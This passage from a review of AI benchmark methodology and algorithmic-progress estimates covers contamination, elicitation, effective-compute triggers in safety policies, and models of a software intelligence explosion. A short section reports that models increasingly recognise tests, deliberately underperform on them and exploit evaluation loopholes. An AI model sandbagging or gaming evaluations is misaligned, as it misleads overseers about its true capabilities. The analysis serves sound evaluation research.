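The most pressing limit for measuring current models is that the battery has very few good questions at level 5 or above. Some of the abilities estimated for OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, were already extrapolations. Measuring the models of late 2026 would require new levels and a rater that can judge them. The rubrics also cover only text, so they leave out most of what agents do. *Scales++* (2025) reuses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, but it also relies on GPT-4o's ratings, so it does not check them independently.

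### Scores that mean the same for different models

Two models with equal scores may not be equally able. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that under item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they miss different questions.

In an invented example, a test has four equally difficult questions. Two have a slope of 2, so they separate strong models from weak ones sharply, and two have a slope of 0.5. Model A gets only the high-slope questions right, and model B gets only the low-slope ones right. Both score 50%. The standard estimate of ability is 0.86 for A and −0.86 for B, because a correct answer to a high-slope question is stronger evidence of ability. An analyst who uses the percentages will report no progress from B to A, while one who uses the ability estimates will report considerable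 progress.

The estimates depend on which models and tests the analyst includes. Zhu lists earlier studies that looked for the separate capabilities underlying benchmark scores. One found three capabilities in 29 models and another found eight in 60, partly because they used different rules for how many to keep. Zhou and colleagues partly avoid this problem by calculating each model's ability profile from its own answers alone, so adding a sixteenth model would not change the other 15 profiles. The profiles are still comparable only if every model took the test under similar conditions.

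### Prompts, tools and inference budget

Getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of is called elicitation, and the result depends on the wording of the prompt, the tools available and how long the model may reason. Jo and Wilson represent the score on question i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the model's underlying capability on that question. The next three terms are shifts caused by the phrasing x, by settings h such as the randomness of the output, and by the context c, which includes any standing instructions. Only ε is random noise. Theories of human testing usually treat everything except θ as noise that averages out, but language models respond to rewording and formatting in systematic ways.

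If a developer tests a new model with a better prompt than its predecessor had, the improvement from the prompt will count as an improvement in the model. If the prompt adds 5 points and a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10, an analyst will record a 3.2-fold compute-equivalent gain from the prompt alone. The difference can be much larger with agents, as it was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified.

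Zhou and colleagues publish their settings, so readers can see how much these could affect the results. Ordinary models could write up to 2,000 tokens per answer and reasoning models up to 16,384. The reasoning models' higher abilities in logic therefore include the effect of a limit about eight times as large. The larger limit is reasonable because these models work by writing long answers. However, the profile of o1 applies to its "low" effort setting and would probably be different at a higher one. A forecast also needs to specify the settings for the score it predicts, because "the score in 2027" could mean the score with a plain prompt and a fixed budget, or the best score that anyone obtains, however much they spend.

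### Contamination and training for the test

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. The model may then answer from memory, in which case its score overstates how well it does on new questions. Developers commonly check for contamination by searching the training data for matching strings of text. *BAITBENCH* (2026) summarizes research showing that this search misses paraphrased questions and datasets derived from the benchmark without copying its text.

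Information can also leak when a developer checks many versions of a model against the same benchmark and keeps the best, even if no test question enters the training data. If 20 equally good versions have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average.

An evaluation report should therefore state what its authors compared and how. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check covers only the tasks compared. If the researchers started from a model that someone else had trained, that model's earlier training data remains unchecked.

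Even a perfect check would miss a more widespread problem, in which developers draw on knowledge of a test without using its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data because the best-known benchmarks are multiple-choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this malpractice, and it is much like a student practising on old exam papers. But it makes scores hard to compare when some models have had more of this training than others.

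Training on the test task is easy to mistake for algorithmic progress. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, newer models seem to score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of pre-training compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for differences in such training by fine-tuning all the models on the same task-related data before testing them. They report that the old and new models then followed the same scaling law.

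In an invented example, an old model and a new one each used 10²³ FLOP, and they score 50% and 60%. If scores rise by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, the new model has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. If the models came out two years apart, the gain is about 3.2 times a year. After further training on the same data, both models score 63%, so the gain falls to 1 and the measured rate of progress falls to zero.

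If algorithmic progress includes better data, practice is real progress on multiple-choice tests and similar work, so the original improvement still has value after the adjustment. But the same gain shouldn't be expected on other kinds of work. It also shouldn't be extrapolated, because a model can go from no practice to enough practice only once. The MMLU result may not hold for every test, but a rate based on one popular benchmark should be checked for the effect of practice before anyone uses it as a rate for AI in general.

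Practice also helps explain the sudden jumps in performance that researchers had seen as models grew. After the adjustment, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at much smaller model sizes, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that most such jumps disappeared. A forecaster who had attributed the jump to scale would have expected the ability far too late.

Contamination often distorts a trend more than a ranking. Zhu reports that removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination from his index of AI prices left the order of the models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but moved the yearly rate of change by 0.49 in natural logarithms, a factor of 1.6. So a leaderboard can be reliable for choosing between models and still give a misleading rate of progress.

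### Models that recognize a test

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Deliberately underperforming on tests would make a model look less capable than it is, and exploiting loopholes would make it look more capable. If either behaviour becomes more common from one generation to the next, it will change the measured trend.

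A test can still be useful when a model recognizes it as a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the task from clues in the surroundings. A task that looks suspicious in itself will look just as suspicious in real use, so the test may still represent real use fairly if the same tasks occur there. Clues that exist only in the test environment make the test unrepresentative. To detect them, the institute compares its tests with records it collects of models working in real deployments.

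### An outcome outside the test

A benchmark that predicts only scores on other benchmarks may be measuring skill at benchmarks. Many buyers and regulators would like to predict economic usefulness, and leaderboards now include tests designed to resemble paid work. *One Capability or Many?* examines whether four of these tests measure anything that the others on the leaderboards miss. The four are GDPval, in which judges compare work on professional tasks; Terminal-Bench, in which agents carry out tasks through a command line; and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, which test customer service and banking work.

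Zhu took all the scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on July 6, 2026. The main analysis uses 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with results on all 12 benchmarks. He fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

In his structural test, he checked whether the economic benchmarks have a factor of their own, meaning a pattern they share beyond what they have in common with all the other benchmarks. He first removed the trend with release date, because newer models tend to do better on every test. He then counted a factor as real only if it accounted for more variation than 95% of the corresponding factors in random data of the same size. Only one general factor passed, so by this test the economic benchmarks measure nothing distinct.

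To test prediction, he hid each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and estimated its scores from the other 11. The table gives the average results.

| Information used | Typical error, in standard deviations | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 0.74 | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.47 | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 0.43 | 81% |

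Three factors predicted better than the simple average, and the 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero, so by this test a single number leaves out information that helps prediction.

The tests disagree mainly because they set different standards, though they also measure different things. Before the adjustment for date, the second factor had a strength of 0.91, and with only 96 configurations it would have needed more than 1.57 to stand out from noise. A pattern too weak to pass that test can still slightly improve predictions. Three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks by at least as much on average, so the missing information isn't specifically economic.

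The predictive result is fairly fragile. It holds for linear methods, which had the smallest errors, but reverses for methods based on decision trees. None of Zhu's criteria for choosing the number of factors gave three. Each time he hid one economic benchmark, he also left the others among the predictors, and he acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a sharper test.

Neither test includes an outcome from outside the leaderboard, as Zhu acknowledges. Validating an economic benchmark would require data such as how long people take to finish real work with each model, or how often clients accept the result. Such data is expensive to collect, and even the productivity experiment with more than 500 professionals was too small to measure the effect of compute reliably.

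### Uncertainty

Only 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks in the review that Zhu cites used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without them, readers can mistake noise for progress. For example, a model that answers 24 of 30 questions correctly scores 80%, with a standard error of about 7 points from the choice of questions alone, so a successor that scores 87% may be no better.

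More questions reduce this error but not the systematic shifts in Jo and Wilson's equation. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. But if all the questions are phrased in a style that lowers one model's score by 5 points, the score will still be 5 points too low, and its interval will be misleadingly narrow. Benchmark designers usually write only one version of each question, so researchers can't detect such a shift from the data. Testing several natural phrasings of each question would reveal it.

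Uncertainty matters most when a result is close to a threshold. Zhu decided in advance that removing the trend with release date should lower the general factor's share of the common variation by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, and he reported a failure. The interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, which is too wide to tell whether the true fall reached 15.

### Whether prediction needs a theory of capability

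Jo and Wilson argue that every evaluation assumes a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. Reporting the average score assumes that all questions are equally informative. Item response theory assumes a hidden ability that makes success more or less likely. Cognitive diagnostic models, which come from educational testing, assume a list of skills that a test-taker either has or lacks, and allow for slips and lucky guesses. They can assume that a question requires all of its associated skills or any one of them.

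Such assumptions change predictions. In the example, the same profile and question gave a 38% or a 12% chance of success, depending on the assumptions. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state which theory they are using and why, and they offer a standard form for doing so. They don't claim that any one theory is correct.

There is a good case for doing without a theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka find that generalizing from test questions to more questions of the same kind requires little measurement theory, because it is an ordinary problem of statistical estimation. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many aspects of deep learning are predictable from observed regularities, such as that performance tends to improve with compute. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple made successful forecasts without defining what the benchmarks measured.

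But Nguyen adds that such regularities usually hold only in closely related settings, unlike the law of gravity, which applies to the Moon as well as to objects on Earth. The Apple curves have the same limitation. If the recipe, the task or the way people use the model changes, a forecaster needs a reason to expect the old pattern to continue, and a theory of capability can provide one.

The comparison by Zhou and colleagues is the most direct evidence on this disagreement. Their fine-tuned Llama was given only the text of the questions, with no definition of any ability. It distinguished successes from failures as well as the ratings did on familiar tasks, but slightly worse on new tasks and clearly worse on new benchmarks. The theory behind the ratings is little more than a list of abilities and a description of each level, and a random forest learned how to combine the ratings without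 any theory. That much theory seems worth having whenever a forecaster is predicting performance on work that differs from the test.

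## Using the measures to check company claims and detect acceleration

AI companies know how much compute they used, which training methods they tried and how well each one scaled. A company's own figure for algorithmic progress could therefore be much better than any outside estimate, but companies rarely explain how they calculated it. To interpret a claimed rate, a reader needs to know the older method used as the baseline, the amount of compute at which the methods were compared, the measure of performance, the resources counted and the uncertainty.

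### Amodei's guess of four times a year

In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that algorithmic progress was "maybe ~4x/year". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes the passage. Amodei calls each innovation a "compute multiplier". A multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He writes that every leading company regularly finds multipliers, often about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10. Eight multipliers of 1.2 would combine to about 4.3 if their gains don't overlap.

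He starts from a rate of 1.68x a year, which he says his team published in 2020. This must be Hernandez and Brown's result for image classifiers, because they found that the training compute required halved every 16 months, which is a 1.68-fold fall each year. He adds that progress has probably sped up significantly since then, and that the old figure left out efficiency and hardware.

| Detail | In Amodei's passage |
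|---|---|
| Older method | None for the 4; AlexNet for the 1.68 |
| Amount of compute | None |
| Measure of performance | A coding task, as an illustration |
| Resources counted | Dollars in the illustration; unclear for the 4 |
| Uncertainty | "I'd guess" and "maybe", with no interval |

Byrnes objects that the number is too large. Amodei had worked mainly on transformer language models for at least seven years, and a fourfold gain each year for seven years compounds to a factor of about 16,000. Byrnes thinks improvements to learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, come to less than a factor of 10. He suspects much of the rest is work on using more of each chip's capacity, which Amodei may count as algorithmic progress although it belongs with hardware.

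One of his examples is a company that runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then find a way to get back to 60%. This makes training 1.5 times faster, which the company could call a compute multiplier of 1.5. But if the company had doubled its chips, it would now be doing only twice as many operations per second as at the start. Anyone who multiplied that doubling by 1.5 would report a threefold rise in effective compute.

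In his other example, a company buys new chips that work well with less precise numbers. Its engineers adapt the training program to the chips, and the price falls by a factor of 1.3. Analysts who track hardware will already have counted this gain, because the new chips do more operations per dollar.

Some of Byrnes's commenters replied that Amodei may have meant a rate of 4 times a year for 2025 only. Byrnes accepts this "to some small extent", but thinks the passage still implies a total gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years. Their reply is stronger than he allows, because Amodei explicitly says that the rate was lower in 2020. If the rate was 1.68 times a year from 2018 to 2020 and then rose steadily to 4 by 2025, the total gain is about 330-fold, well below the 2,200-fold that the well-known 2024 estimate of 3 times a year would give over the same period.

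Double counting also can't explain why outside estimates are similar. Ho and colleagues based theirs on the number of operations in each training run, which doesn't depend on how busy the chips are. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient per operation each year and each dollar buys 30% more operations, the cost of training falls 3.9-fold a year. Amodei may have meant something like this, although his passage is too vague to tell. Byrnes's warning still applies to anyone who uses the figure, and nobody should multiply it by the growth in compute until Amodei says whether it includes hardware.

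### Effective compute in safety policies

Companies have also used effective compute to decide when to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set the interval at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a sixfold increase. All three companies have since revised these documents, so these intervals may not match the current rules.

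Unlike a threshold in plain FLOP, such a rule accounts for better algorithms, but the company has to know how fast its algorithms are improving. Suppose a test is due whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, and training compute grows fivefold a year. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the next test is due after about 6 months, and if they improve 10-fold, after about 4. If training compute stops growing, the gap widens, with the test due after about 15 months at the slower rate and about 7 at the faster one. A company that relies on an informal guess, such as Anthropic's figure of 3 times a year for gains from post-training, could easily test several months too late.

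Measured progress also depends on the reference algorithm. The same series of models can show rapid progress against an LSTM and none against a recent transformer, so a company that measured its gains against its latest method would reach the trigger later than one that used an old method.

Testing models directly avoids most of these problems. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments for chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. A company that tests models directly still needs a rule for when to run the tests, but it doesn't need to convert its improvements into compute to find out whether a model is dangerous.

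### Why models of an intelligence explosion depend on r

The rate of algorithmic progress matters most in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each improvement in their algorithms speeds up the next, without any more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns to research. Many models of the process depend on a number called r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate it:

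r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of inputs to AI research

The growth rates are logarithmic, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If doubling the effort doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

In the simplest models, the outcome depends on whether r is above or below 1. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling their efficiency doubles the research done each month. To double efficiency again, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The work therefore grows by that factor from one doubling to the next while its speed grows by a factor of 2, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next three go as follows:

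| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6.0 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6.0 months | 4.2 months |

The published estimates of algorithmic progress differ too much to show which row is right. If research input grows fourfold a year, algorithmic progress of 3 times a year gives an r of 0.79, and progress of 10 times a year gives 1.66. In his survey for Epoch AI, Ho says that replacing the old estimate of 3 with his own guess of 10 should raise r "several-fold". Because r depends on the logarithms of these rates, it rises only about 2.1-fold, but that still takes it across the threshold in this example.

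*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a more detailed model, in which AI systems must become able to do more research tasks and also become cheaper to run on the tasks they can already do. Progress on one can't make up for a lack of progress on the other. An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of its simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

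### Two calculations from the same year

Estimates of r have a further problem if some algorithms save more compute at larger scale. Past measurements come from years when training compute was growing quickly, but in a software intelligence explosion it would be nearly constant. Davidson gives the example of a mixture of experts that saves a factor of 1.1 in small training runs and 4 in large ones. If researchers discover it while runs are small, scale up a thousandfold and then measure the gain, they will record a factor of 4, although they would have gained only 1.1 if compute had stayed constant.

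He then works through a single year at one company, again with invented numbers. In 2025, the company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026, it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and new algorithms. It can calculate the year's algorithmic gain in two ways:

- It can take the 2026 model's performance and ask how much compute the 2025 algorithms would have needed to match it. The answer is 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gain is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.
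- It can retrain the 2026 algorithms with the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP and ask how much compute the 2025 algorithms would have needed to match that smaller model. The answer is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain is 2.5.

The second calculation is the right one for r, because it holds training compute constant. Davidson guesses that rumours of "10x/year" gains come from the first calculation. But he expects the bias to be small, since companies probably measure their progress every few months. If compute triples in a year, it grows by only about a third in three months, so a new method's advantage has little time to widen before the company measures it.

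But even the bias in his own example could change the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown. The first calculation gives 3.3 before rounding, and a gain of 2.5 is 24% smaller in logarithms. An r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9 if it were also 24% lower.

Ho thinks that existing estimates of r could be far too high. The models behind them attribute progress to research effort, sometimes together with the compute used for experiments, and to his knowledge none counts the growth of training runs as a source of measured progress. If most of the gain since LSTMs came from scaling up two innovations, research effort explains much less of the progress. Davidson had taken this possibility seriously two months earlier. His *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) supposes that progress might be half as fast with constant training compute. That would halve r, which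 he thought "could very plausibly block" an intelligence explosion.

Forethought's earlier analysis of the LSTM experiments implies about a halving, since the doubling time rose from 7 to 13 months when compute stayed fixed. Ho and Davidson disagree less than it seems, because they have different measurements in mind. Ho is right about public estimates that compare methods many years apart, while Davidson is probably right about a company that compares this quarter's methods with last quarter's. Davidson's argument, however, relies on a guess about what companies do in private.

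Even with the measurement corrected, limited compute would be another obstacle. A review that Epoch AI published found that the largest algorithmic advances have historically needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Barnett's finding that half of 36 innovations needed no more compute than GPT-2 is compatible with this if the innovations that needed little compute are mostly small ones. In that case, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might produce many small improvements and few large ones.

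Ho also sees possible ways around the obstacle, such as methods that help a lot without more training compute, or better practice problems for reinforcement learning. He suspects such methods are hard to find, since otherwise people would already have found them. After his survey, he thought an explosion was less likely than before, but he still put the chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year at roughly 15%.

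Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed to settle the question. His two calculations require the scaling curve of the old algorithms, the performance of the new model, and the performance of the new algorithms at the old budget. To estimate r, outsiders would also need to know how fast the company's research input had grown, in both staff and experimental compute. Testing the new algorithms at the old budget requires an extra training run, which in his example would take a third as much compute as the new model. That is a lot for a measurement. A company could use less compute by comparing the old and new algorithms at several smaller scales, but it would then have to extrapolate.

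Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson, also argues for publication, on the grounds that the data that would settle the question is inside the companies.

### Looking for a break in the trend

Without that data, outsiders can still check whether capability is rising faster than before. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability scale would reveal a sudden acceleration. They fitted two joined straight lines to the leading models' scores, estimating the date of the join from the data. They counted a change as an acceleration if the second line was at least twice as steep as the first.

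The method was first tested on simulated data, where the timing of each acceleration was known. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months when all models sped up. Accelerations of 4 or 8 times were hardly easier to detect. Noise mattered much more. Raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did.

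The test gives too many false alarms to confirm an acceleration on its own. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At that average rate, if there were a 20% chance that progress had doubled in speed and the test caught 90% of real doublings, an alarm would raise the chance of a real doubling only to 37%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, which seems right.

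On the real data, the two lines joined in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 after, which is 1.95 times as fast and just short of the threshold of 2. METR's time horizons showed a similar change, with the doubling time falling from about 7 months to about 4. This supports the result, but the confirmation isn't fully independent because the two measures cover many of the same models.

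Reasoning models are the most likely explanation, because every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The two lines join several months before the first reasoning model, but that date depends on the fit and needn't match any event exactly. The method also can't represent a single jump. If reasoning training raised capability once and progress then continued at its old speed, two lines, the second steeper, could still fit the data better than one straight line.

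An acceleration in capability is also different from an acceleration in algorithms, since faster growth in compute can cause it too. Suppose that compute grew fivefold a year throughout, and that capability rises by 0.168 units for each unit of log compute, as Ho and colleagues estimated from Meta's models. The slopes then imply algorithmic progress of 1.6 times a year before the join and 12 times a year after it. In logarithms, algorithmic progress became five times as fast while capability growth became twice as fast. These figures depend heavily on the 0.168 estimate, but they show why anyone reporting that progress is "twice as fast" should name the quantity that doubled.

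### Conflicting reports from inside the companies

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main finding, as summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR judged that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration.

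Its comparison period begins almost exactly when Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up. If both accelerations are real, progress at Anthropic in 2026 was nearly four times as fast as the leading models' progress before the spring of 2024. METR also had to judge how much of the change came from AI and how much from other causes, such as more compute, and that judgement is harder to check than the change in speed.

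Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own work. In its October report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and found that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article gives no measurement of the effect. It mentions that Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

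The article also reports that between April and September, the share of the lab's code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from nearly 44% to 91%. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. These figures measure who writes the code, which can change a great deal without much effect on the speed of research. If programming takes up 30% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 73% as long as before. That is a speedup of only 1.37 times, and less if researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

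So Kavukcuoglu and the October report could both be right. If each new improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI to keep progress steady. AI would then be a major factor in the lab's progress without making it faster than before. To show how much AI contributes, Google would have to estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI.
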